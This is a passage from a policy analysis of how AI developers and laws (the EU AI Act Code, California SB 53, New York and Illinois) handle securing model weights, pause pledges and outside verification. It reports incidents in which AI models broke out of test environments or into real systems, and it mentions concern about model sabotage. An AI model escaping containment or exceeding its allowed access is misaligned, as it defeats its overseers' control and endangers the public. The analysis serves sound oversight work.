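OpenAI has kept its strict requirements but allows itself to relax them, much as Anthropic's second version did. Under its 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires if it can "rigorously confirm" that another company has developed or released a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must then meet three conditions:

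- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI must publicly acknowledge that it is making the change.
- Its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support this claim.

These conditions make the clause narrower than a general permission to keep up with competitors. They are also harder to apply to theft than to misuse. OpenAI can test a rival's safeguards against misuse by seeing which requests its public model refuses. It can't test how well a rival guards its weights in a similar way, because companies keep those details private. To show that its own protection was still better, OpenAI would have to disclose facts about its defences that could help an attacker.

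For the risk of theft, the first condition should be hard to meet unless the rival has published its weights. If both companies keep their weights secret, a second poorly guarded model gives thieves another chance, as the earlier calculation of marginal risk showed. A company could still argue that the added risk was too small to be meaningful, since the framework gives no figure for what counts as meaningful.

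The third condition requires little, because OpenAI's protection only has to be stronger than one careless competitor's. If OpenAI protected its weights at SL3 and the competitor at SL1, this condition alone would let OpenAI drop to SL2. OpenAI has been rewriting the framework since August 2026, so the clause may be changed or removed.

### What the weaker promise costs

The most direct reply to Anthropic is that a promise to stop matters most under competition. A company with no close rivals can wait for better security and may not need a rule requiring it. When rivals are close, its leaders have the strongest reasons to continue, so a rule that lapses at that point fails to restrain them when it is most needed. Anthropic can answer that a promise it would break under pressure would not restrain it either. Williams and Freund largely accept this, having already thought the company unlikely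 to pause.

Still, Williams and Freund think the old promise did some good. It meant that releasing a badly protected model would do more damage to Anthropic's reputation, so dropping it makes such a release more likely. A pause would also have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously, because it would have meant giving up revenue. They expect much less reaction to a Risk Report in which Anthropic calls the industry's risk unacceptable and then justifies continuing. Karnofsky's doubts about the public's response apply to a pause while the evidence is ambiguous, and they are weaker if a company can show that its model is dangerous and its weights are exposed.

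Other developers may also copy the weaker commitments. According to Williams and Freund, eleven companies adopted frameworks after Anthropic, many modelled on its policy. They worry that some will use version 3 as an excuse to drop their own promises to pause, without adding anything like the Roadmap or the Risk Reports. Karnofsky hopes that others will copy the new documents and compete on their quality. But a report can only describe poor protection against theft, and can't keep the weights safe until it improves.

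Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3 but became more positive as they studied it. They compare three options Anthropic had. It could have kept its promise and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise on paper but used the exception, which would have encouraged it to understate the risk it was adding. Or it could admit that it wouldn't pause alone and offer more transparency, which is what it did and what they prefer. But they note that Anthropic had let many people believe the promise was binding, and that some of those people now trust its other commitments less.

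They also argue that if, as Anthropic reasons, no company can safely stop alone, the remedy is a rule that stops all of them, and they thought Anthropic was doing less to obtain one than its argument required. Anthropic's chief executive has since gone further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines a law that would include outside testing, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems by themselves) and control over the pace of frontier development. He still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", but says the industry must slow down enough to proceed safely.

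Others reject the strategy of making the race safer by leading it. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, condemned Anthropic in November 2026 for racing towards AI that can build itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). On this view, a company that stays at the front pressures its rivals to hurry, so it helps create the competition it cites as its reason for not stopping. Amodei concedes that leading speeds up the field, but writes that it also gives Anthropic more power to raise standards.

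### When the rival is also the thief

Staying ahead of careless rivals is a weaker reason to accept the risk of theft than to accept most other risks. A developer that continues with poor safeguards against misuse may harm the public, but it keeps its lead. If its security is poor, one of those rivals can steal the model's weights, catch up, and build on them.

A simple calculation shows how long a pause can be before it costs more lead than it protects. Let L be the developer's lead in months and c the length of the pause. Let p₀ be the chance that the rival steals the weights without the pause, and p₁ the chance with the better security that the pause makes possible. If a theft wipes out the lead, the expected lead is (1 − p₀) × L without the pause and (1 − p₁) × (L − c) with it. The pause preserves more lead if

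c < L × (p₀ − p₁) / (1 − p₁)

Suppose the lead is six months and, as in the earlier invented examples, better security cuts the state's chance of theft from 20% to 7.5% a year. The pause is worthwhile if it lasts less than about three and a half weeks. If the chance fell from 60% to 10%, a pause of up to 3.3 months would be worthwhile. For safeguards that don't affect theft, p₀ and p₁ are equal, so any pause just shortens the lead.

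So the threat of theft doesn't always justify stopping, even for a developer that cares only about staying ahead. It justifies a short pause when the security work is nearly finished, or a longer one when the current defences are very weak. The formula leaves out the harm that thieves might do and the risk in later years, both of which favour a longer pause. It also assumes that a rival can catch up just by stealing a copy. A rival would gain less from the theft if it lacked the chips to use the model or had already distilled much of the model's ability.

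The calculation applies to a rival that a state might help by stealing the developer's weights. It applies poorly to an ordinary commercial competitor, which is unlikely to break into the developer's servers and could lawfully overtake the developer during the pause. But the state could also steal the competitor's weights, so if the competitor takes the lead, the theft may happen there instead.

In its recommendations, Anthropic recognises that rivals may try to steal model weights. It would set the required security according to the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible safety regime, and companies inside such a regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. So the fewer developers and states join, the more security each developer needs. Yet under Appendix A, Anthropic's duty to wait for that security is weakest when its rivals don't cooperate. The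 company has a collective-action reason for not wanting to bear the burden alone, but that reason doesn't make its weights any safer.

Anthropic could reply that theft is a small part of the total risk. In the changelog of version 3.4, it explains why it excluded engineers with access from the ASL-3 standard in 2025. It feared that large numbers of people would use an unguarded model for weapons, and thought this more likely to result from a universal way around the model's refusals than from theft. At the first AI research threshold, it was mainly worried about sabotage by the model itself. This reasoning is much less convincing at the threshold Anthropic says it has now reached, for which it names theft by groups backed by leading states in its own recommendations.

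### Sharing the cost of better security

A joint standard would remove much of the disadvantage of stopping, because competitors would have to wait too. Anthropic would like independent bodies to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. It wants countries to align their rules so that developers don't gain by moving to the country with the least demanding rules. It suggests that standards organisations and auditors could do some of this work by voluntary agreement until governments act.

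Such an agreement on security needs people who can inspect each company's defences without publishing them. Embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, are a possible starting point. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and the White House's voluntary accord with AI companies encourages similar steps. If evaluators could confirm that every company met SL3, no company could justify weaker protection by guessing that a rival's was worse.

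Agreement with a foreign state is harder. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its chip export controls. But a promise not to steal weights would be difficult to verify, since the victim may never notice a theft. Developers would still have to protect themselves against the state that made the promise.

Governments can also help companies protect their weights. A company can't run counter-intelligence operations against a foreign spy agency, and it usually can't see classified evidence that a state has compromised one of its suppliers. Some of the technical work could be shared, including work on the specialised hardware that RAND recommended for serving customers from highly secure machines. If one of Anthropic's moonshot projects succeeded, publishing the method would make its rivals' weights safer too, and a thief who could no longer steal any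 company's weights would gain less from Anthropic's lead.

All of this takes time, and a developer has to decide what to promise in the meantime. Williams and Freund suggest modest commitments a company could make alone, such as minimum staffing or spending on its Roadmap goals, or board approval before deploying models above a certain level of ability. A developer could add a pause with a fixed maximum length. For example, it might promise to stop for up to three months if it misses a stated security level, announce the reason, and require board approval to restart earlier. Rivals would gain at most three months, and the developer would have a deadline for its security work and a credible way to warn others.

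## What the law requires

A law can require stricter security of every developer it covers, so that none has to accept it alone. Four recent laws deal with the security of model weights: the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. None sets a security level that developers must reach, and only the European law lets a regulator keep a model off the market.

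| Law | Must developers secure weights before release? | Does it set a level? | Can it stop training or release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Yes under the Code, which is optional; disputed under the Act itself | No. Protection must be "adequate" | The Commission can restrict a model in the EU. Companies that sign the Code also promise not to continue development if the risk is unacceptable |
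| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | They must publish how they secure them, and do what they publish | No | No; it provides for fines |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much as in California | No | No; it provides for fines |
| Illinois, SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Much as in California, with a yearly outside audit | No | No; it provides for fines |

### Following a policy or meeting a standard

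A law can require a developer to publish a security policy and follow it, or it can require the developer's security to reach a given standard. Under the first kind of law, the developer decides how much security it must provide. Suppose developer A promises SL2 and reaches it, while developer B promises SL4 but reaches only SL3. Only B has broken the law, even though its weights are better protected. If the law instead required SL3, B would comply and A would not.

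A duty to publish and follow a policy therefore gives companies a reason to promise little. But under such a duty, legislators don't have to decide what good security looks like in a field where experts disagree and methods keep changing. The state can also enforce what was once a voluntary promise, although the company can still rewrite it.

The three American laws are of this first kind. The AI Act does impose a standard, but a vague one.

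### The AI Act and its Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act requires an adequate level of cybersecurity for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" and for the physical infrastructure they run on, but the Act doesn't define "adequate". Under the Act, a model is presumed to belong to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

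The details are in a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted for the Commission, the EU's executive. Signing it is optional, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may show in other ways that they comply with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

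The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the Code that deals with theft. Each company that signs must define a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its defences are meant to stop. The goal must include non-state outsiders, insiders and "other expected threat actors", and must take account of the current and expected capabilities of the company's models. The Code does not name a RAND level, and mentions RAND's report only as an example of guidance that a company can compare its measures with.

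The company therefore chooses how strong an attacker to plan for. The Code doesn't specify whether the goal must include intelligence agencies, or which insiders it must cover. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excluded engineers who can request access to the weights. A regulator could argue that such a goal leaves out the most important insiders.

The Code is more specific about the measures themselves. Among other things, a company must:

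- keep a register of every device and location where it stores unreleased weights;
- set up alerts for when somebody copies weights to a device the company doesn't manage;
- encrypt weights in storage and in transit, and decrypt them only into temporary memory for legitimate use;
- check at least every six months which people and programs have access;
- run background checks on staff who have access or might reasonably get it.

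A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. It may also phase in the measures as its model becomes more capable, so it doesn't need all of them for the first checkpoint. The duty lasts until the company publishes or securely deletes the weights, so it covers retired models in storage.

The Code exempts any model less capable than one whose weights anybody can download. This exemption reflects the argument from marginal risk. Epoch AI estimates that open models have recently trailed the best closed ones by four to six months, so a company could claim the exemption for a model within months of releasing it. The Code doesn't specify how to compare the two models, even though a closed model could score lower than an open one overall and still be better at designing pathogens.

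### A promise not to proceed

Companies that sign the Code may continue developing a model, release it or use it only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. Their security measures must keep the risks from theft at an acceptable level. Together, these commitments amount to a security condition on training, internal use and release.

But each company writes its own test for acceptable risk. It has to justify the test, add a safety margin and define at least one tier of risk that the model has not yet reached. It may estimate the probability of harm in words such as "unlikely" and doesn't have to set a numerical limit. Two companies with the same chance of having their weights stolen could reach opposite decisions and both comply, if each could justify its test.

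### When the duty begins

The Code applies throughout a model's lifecycle, including development before release. But a company doesn't have to describe its Security Goal and its measures to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, until it submits a Model Report. The report is due when the model goes on the market or, in some cases, up to 15 business days afterwards. By then, a model that was dangerous before release may have been exposed to theft for months.

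It is disputed whether the Act itself covers a model before release. According to Punto Informatico, some legal experts think it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official said in October 2026 that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model escaped its test environment and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also treats the question as open.

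The official was talking about models that escape. A thief who copies an unreleased model and secretly runs it outside the EU does not clearly affect the EU market. If the official's reading holds, the European duty to secure weights before release will depend mainly on promises by companies that chose to sign the Code.

Companies that sign must also report serious incidents. If they learn of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including the removal of its weights, they have five days to make a first report to the AI Office. The reports go to the regulator, so this rule could improve the public record only indirectly.

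### The Commission's powers and first requests

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). If the Commission restricted access to a model, the developer would lose its European customers. That wouldn't directly stop a training run in the United States, but the lost revenue might make the developer reconsider one.

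The Commission first used these powers in late August, when it sent developers two sets of requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. One set, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies. In the other, the Commission asked how developers protect their models against "physical, human and AI-related risks", how they use outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients of the second set, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed that they included some of the most advanced developers.

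The letters were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company does not have to answer a simple request about an AI *system*, though the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. Mondaq also describes requests for information in general as legally binding, so it is unclear how far the developers were obliged to reply. They replied, and the AI Office was still analysing their answers in early November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

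Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that on 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their models had broken out of test environments. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, and how the companies had changed their security practices in response. Virkkunen told ECO that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

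Virkkunen said that formal investigations could follow. As of early December 2026, the Commission appears not to have announced any evaluation, restriction or fine under these rules. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to use the full range of powers. They objected that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check them. On security, for example, the Commission can read that a developer keeps a register of its model copies, but someone has to look for copies missing from it.

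### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties fall on large developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). This covers insiders and the months before release, both of which company policies have tended to address poorly. But a company can meet the requirement by accurately describing weak practices. It may also redact the published text to protect its cybersecurity, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's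 *California’s SB 53*. Redacting network details is reasonable, but redactions can also hide which attackers the company expects to stop.

The developer must also explain how it reviews its safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company (Mayer Brown, 2025). This requirement comes closest to a security condition because it connects the safeguards to a decision. However, the law does not require any particular decision if the safeguards fall short.

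The incident-reporting rules may not cover a theft of model weights that hasn't yet hurt anyone. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes reportable incidents such as unauthorised access to the weights or a loss of control "resulting in death or bodily injury". If the injury condition applies to both, a developer whose weights were stolen by a foreign state would not have to report the theft under this rule until somebody used them to hurt people, which would be too late for the warning to be of much use.

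California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A hypothetical company with yearly revenue of $20 billion would take in that much in about 26 minutes. The European maximum, 3% of yearly revenue, would be $600 million for the same company. In California, damage to the company's reputation may be a stronger deterrent than the penalty.

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen its AI safety laws and called for better cybersecurity throughout development, "specifically to prevent frontier models from circumventing internal security controls" (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). That would improve containment, but OpenAI did not ask for a required level of protection against theft.

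### New York and Illinois

New York came close to adopting a standard. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the RAISE Act as the legislature first passed it. That version required companies to have reasonable cybersecurity protections and to avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. "Reasonable" is as vague as "adequate", but a court could have used it to judge a company's security, whatever the company had promised.

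New York then amended the act, and the version that takes effect on 1 January 2027 follows the template of California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds that the California, New York and Illinois laws have nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement. New York therefore appears to have replaced a loose standard with a duty for developers to publish and follow their own policies.

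Illinois also uses the template, including the passage on unreleased weights, and requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that they must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. This would expose a company that weakened its security standard just before a model had to meet it, but it wouldn't prevent the change.

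Illinois also requires an independent audit every year from 2028. According to Carahsoft, the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. DLA Piper (2026) adds that the auditor gets access to all necessary materials and must follow the developer's security rules. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

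Audits solve one of the two problems with the Californian approach, because an outsider checks whether the company follows its published framework. The other problem remains because the auditor compares the company's security only with the company's own framework, so in the earlier example developer A would pass at SL2 and developer B would fail at SL3.

Outside audits may become more common. Two members of Congress have circulated a draft bill that would have the federal government license organisations to audit large developers. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 also provides for outside auditors. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported that the signatories' commitments are voluntary. A company that skipped its audit would therefore break no law.

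### What OpenAI publishes to comply

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 to serve as both the framework that SB 53 requires and the public summary of the longer framework that the Code of Practice requires. The Code's influence is clear in how OpenAI groups its security measures, under headings that closely match four in the Code's appendix: protection of unreleased weights, "hardening interface-access", insider threats and security assurance.

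Under the first heading, OpenAI reports continuous monitoring and physical security at the sites that host the weights, in addition to the encryption and access controls described earlier. Under the others, it says it limits how fast anyone can draw data through software connected to the weights, regularly reviews who may use that software, and screens employees and contractors. It doesn't mention the register of copies called for in the Code, or say how many people have access.

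The most important omission is the Security Goal, since OpenAI doesn't specify which attackers its controls should stop. The AI Office may know more, because the Code entitles it to the full framework and to a Model Report that describes the goal. California's law relies mainly on publication, but a reader there can't tell whether OpenAI plans to stop a criminal gang or an intelligence agency.

OpenAI's rule on when to stop is clearer for release than for training. If the remaining risk is above acceptable levels, OpenAI does not deploy the model until further measures reduce the risk. If the risk is acceptable, the model "may be approved for continued development and internal use". This implies OpenAI would withhold approval from a riskier model, but the document does not explicitly promise to stop training one. The document also limits its risk assessment process to released models and,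 "in some cases", internal models that might get around human oversight. That passage does not name theft of an internal model as a risk.

The attorney general could still act if OpenAI broke its own framework, for example if it stopped encrypting unreleased weights. OpenAI also promises to reassess the framework at least every 12 months and to publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days.

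### California's case against OpenAI

The first major enforcement action in California relies on older law. After the Hugging Face break-in, Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) quotes him as saying that developers have a legal responsibility not to enable cyberattacks "either during model testing and development" or afterwards. He evidently doesn't share the doubt in Brussels about whether the law covers models in testing.

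Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). He claims that this was a public nuisance and violated the state's ban on unfair or fraudulent business practices. Press reports mention no claim under SB 53. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards since July.

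The case is about containment, and no court has ruled on it. But the same arguments could apply to a developer that kept dangerous weights on poorly secured computers. Bonta also claims that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive, so a company that overstated its protection against theft could face a similar claim. If a judge can order a company to change how it develops models, California may be able to restrict training through a lawsuit, even though SB 53 gives it no such power.

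## How outside observers judge whether a developer keeps to the condition

A developer with good security has trouble proving it, because the details that would convince an outsider would also help a thief. In October 2024 Anthropic listed decoys among its planned defences, including fake model weights that would expose anyone who accessed them. Mentioning the decoys revealed little, but it would be hard to prove that they worked without revealing where they were. Anthropic described its plans only in outline, and wrote that it had weighed transparency against the need to protect such details.

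Outsiders therefore see mostly claims, some of them partly redacted. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) describes ten security controls, such as limits on outgoing data, and marks a redaction in the description of one. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, the company listed ten controls again in August but redacted caveats on six without identifying which six. A reader can't tell whether the defences had weakened or Anthropic had begun to record weaknesses that were already there.

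### What each kind of evidence can show

Evidence of good security is strong if a developer with poor security would struggle to produce it. The first five rows of the table run from weakest to strongest by that test. The last row is not part of this ranking, because employees and incidents can reveal a failure but can rarely show that security is good.

| Evidence | What an outsider can learn | What remains open |
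|---|---|---|
| Policy texts and change logs | What the developer promised, and when it changed the promise | Whether anybody carried it out |
| System cards and Risk Reports | Which controls the developer reports and which attackers it leaves out | Whether the controls work, and what the redactions hide |
| Certificates such as ISO 27001 and SOC 2 | Whether an outside auditor found an orderly security programme | Whether the programme would stop a capable attacker |
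| Penetration tests by named outsiders | Whether these testers got through in the time they had | How a better-equipped attacker would do |
| Reviews by outsiders with confidential access | Whether unpublished evidence supports the developer's claim | Anything the developer withheld or doesn't know |
| Employees' reports and disclosed incidents | That a particular control failed | Whether the other controls work |

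A confidential reviewer's approval can be much stronger evidence than a developer's own public statement, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an observer thinks a developer is equally likely to meet its security standard or fall short. Suppose also that 95% of developers that meet their standard publicly claim to meet it, and 80% of those that fall short make the same claim. The claim should then raise the observer's estimate that the developer meets its standard only from 50% to 54%. If a reviewer with confidential access confirms 80% of the developers that meet the standard and wrongly confirms 10% of the others, the reviewer's approval alone would raise the estimate from 50% to 89%.

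Policy texts are the best source on whether a standard has changed. Anthropic dates every version of its policy, and by May 2026 it had published copies with the changes marked for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3. It had not done so for version 3.0, the rewrite that dropped the promise to pause, so readers have to compare that version with the previous one themselves. On the same page, Anthropic admits to some lapses. In 2024 it reported finishing one round of tests three days late and running others without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Such admissions are more believable than a company's praise for itself because it has little reason to invent them, but the company still chooses which lapses to report.

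Risk Reports are most useful when they disclose something unflattering to the company. According to the security blog, Anthropic stated in August that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet keep out sophisticated insiders or states with new methods of attack. The August report also disclosed a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). An observer who looked only at released models would have overlooked that model's weights. But Anthropic describes its risks in phrases such as "very low but not negligible", which observers cannot compare with a numerical limit.

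### Certificates and penetration tests

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company decides which parts of its business its security programme covers, assesses the risks and chooses its controls, and an auditor checks that it follows this process. For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines the controls a company has described, and a "Type 2" report covers how they worked over a period of months. These audits can find, for example, that a company promised to review everyone's access twice a year but didn't do it.

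Neither standard specifies an attacker the company must stop or requires the auditor to attempt a theft. An auditor might pick 25 requests for access to the weights and find a colleague's approval for each. All 25 records would still be in order if an intelligence agency had used an unknown software flaw to get around the approval system.

An observer should also check what a certificate covers, because a company can have the product it sells certified but leave out the machines it uses for research. The wording of a company's security claims also matters. In its February report, Anthropic says it has "attempted to broadly align" its security programme with SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and a related standard for AI. This is a weaker claim than saying an auditor has certified every system that holds the weights.

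A penetration test measures security more directly, since somebody tries to get in. In 2024 Anthropic planned to have a range of outside specialists simulate sophisticated attacks, including attacks by insiders, but it did not name the specialists. A named tester has a reputation to lose and can answer questions. To interpret the result, an observer needs to know how long the testers had, what access they started with, which systems were off limits and how far they got. If testers start with an ordinary employee's account and fail to reach the weights in two months, that is much better evidence of security than if they fail after a week outside the company's firewall.

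Developers name some outside organisations that test what their models can do and how they behave. Anthropic, for example, names the UK's AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI, and METR in its list of voluntary commitments. Because these organisations test the models, their names in a system card are no evidence about how well the company guards its weights.

### Employees and incidents

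In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic promises to share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees. It also lets staff report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public.

As an invented example, suppose a report contains a false statement about security and each of its 200 readers independently has a 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one does is 87%. If each reader's chance is only 0.1%, that falls to 18%. The lower figure may be closer to the truth for security, because most readers wouldn't know whether a limit on outgoing data works as described. Until July 2026, Anthropic had promised the full text to all staff with ordinary clearance. It narrowed the group because some facts were important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to share so widely,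 so secrecy conflicts with accountability inside the company too.

Disclosed incidents can show that a documented control was not working in practice. The security blog describes one from the August report. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 contractors had about 133 million exchanges with Anthropic's models without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the record of what they would have caught, and Anthropic did not notice for eleven months. Those filters guard against misuse, but a control against theft could fail in the same way. For example, every Risk Report could list a limit on outgoing data while a forgotten exception kept that limit switched off on one group of machines.

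In another incident, contractors at outside firms exploited a flaw to obtain a key that gave access to several models, including Mythos Preview. Anthropic said that nobody reached the weights and that it contained the problem within 90 minutes of discovering it. But Mythos Preview had been reachable for roughly two weeks, which matters more for theft than the response time because a thief may need only days to copy the weights.

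Incident counts are a poor way to compare companies, because a company that discloses nothing appears to have had no incidents. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was moderately reassured by the August disclosures, on the assumption that Anthropic had not left out the worst. Outsiders can partly test that assumption by asking how the company searched. After Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported that its models had broken into real systems in three of them, a US congressman asked which period and models the runs covered, and whether the company could now confirm that there were no other cases. The follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) lists these among the questions Anthropic had not fully answered. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it was planning an independent review of the incidents with METR.

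### A procedure for the observer

An observer who can't inspect the defences can still check how the developer reached its decision. The observer can start by collecting the dated documents, saving copies, and putting the events on a timeline.

1. **Did the developer fix the standard before the model reached the threshold?** Look for an earlier text that names the attackers to stop or the measures to take. Anthropic had published its ASL-3 standard before Claude Opus 4, whereas OpenAI appears not to have published the Critical standard it applied to GPT-6 Astra. Without an earlier text, a "standard" may just describe whatever security the company already had.
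2. **Which came first, the finding on capability or the finding on security?** The best order is to have the security ready first, as Anthropic said it did with Opus 4. OpenAI announced on one day that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient. In such a case, look for the date when the company first suspected the problem, which for Astra was 25 days earlier. At the invented rate of 2% a month used in earlier examples, 25 days carry a 1.6% chance of theft.
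3. **Who decided that the security was good enough?** Note whether that person would lose money or status by refusing, whether anyone could overrule them, and whether an outsider checked the evidence. At both companies, senior executives decided.
4. **What work continued in the meantime?** "We paused" is incomplete until the company says what it paused. Check training, internal use, testing by partners and storage separately. OpenAI stopped the Astra work that failed its new requirements and carried on with the rest.
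5. **Did the developer change the standard or the threshold shortly before it applied?** Compare the versions line by line, including footnotes and definitions. Anthropic put its exclusion of engineers with access to the weights into a footnote in the same month that it released Opus 4.

A security standard's definitions can leave a large gap in protection even when nobody has changed them. Anthropic's standard does not cover theft by insiders with access to "systems that process model weights." Those insiders could be only Anthropic's own engineers, or they could also include employees of a cloud company who can physically reach the machines. Under the second reading, the standard would protect against far fewer people. An observer should ask Anthropic which reading it uses before accepting that it meets the standard.

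Changing a rule just before it would apply is a warning sign but doesn't prove bad faith. Thezvi now expects leading developers to alter or get around a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects them to act when a model is plainly dangerous but technically falls short of the threshold. He accepts that companies must sometimes be able to loosen their rules, because otherwise they would never write strict ones. But he wants changes made when a rule is about to apply to meet a much higher standard, even if keeping the rule has real drawbacks. An observer can ask whether the company's reason for the change would have been just as good a year earlier. If so, the company should explain why it waited.

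Secrecy is a weak excuse for leaving these five questions unanswered, because a thief learns almost nothing from the date a company decided its security was sufficient or the name of the executive who decided it. Even good answers to all five are not enough, since the developer's standard might stop only amateurs. The observer also has to ask which attackers the standard covers.

### Ratings and indexes

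Several organisations grade AI companies on safety. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas. The institute gathered evidence up to 3 June from company documents, research papers, benchmarks and press reports. It also sent the companies a survey, which five answered. A company's overall score is the average of its scores in the six areas, on a scale from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

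| Company | Overall grade | Overall score | Grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

These grades contain very little information about theft. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot assess what companies invest in protecting their weights, because they rarely disclose it. It also has to assume that official reports are truthful.

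Even if the information were available, it would barely affect the overall score. Protection of model weights fits best under "risk treatment", one of four indicators in the area of safety frameworks. The experts decided for themselves how much each indicator counted, but if all four counted equally, risk treatment would make up one twenty-fourth of the overall score. A company that went from F to A on risk treatment would then gain 0.17 points overall, less than half the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI.

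The index is better evidence about promises. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and it urged Anthropic to restore its pledge. Anyone can check this finding against the published policies. The institute also found that companies' frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear statement of who decides.

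SaferAI, a non-profit research group, rates companies' published frameworks and last updated its ratings in July 2026. It looks at how a company identifies risks, whether it turns its risk tolerance into measurable thresholds, what safeguards it plans and who is responsible. A high rating means that a company has written a good framework, but it can't show whether the company follows it, since a framework that promises SL4 would read the same whether the company protected its weights at SL4 or SL2.

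AI Lab Watch took a broader view of what companies do to avert catastrophe, but it was last updated in September 2025, before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and before Astra. METR's comparison of twelve published policies does not score security.

These assessments also overlap. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence, though its own experts did the grading. It also used AI Lab Watch's records of safety research. An observer therefore shouldn't count agreement among the assessments as several independent confirmations that a company does well.

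The word "security" in a title doesn't always mean protection against theft. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, ranks four leading models by how much it would cost an attacker to trick them reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Someone who steals a model's weights can avoid that cost by training the model to stop refusing.

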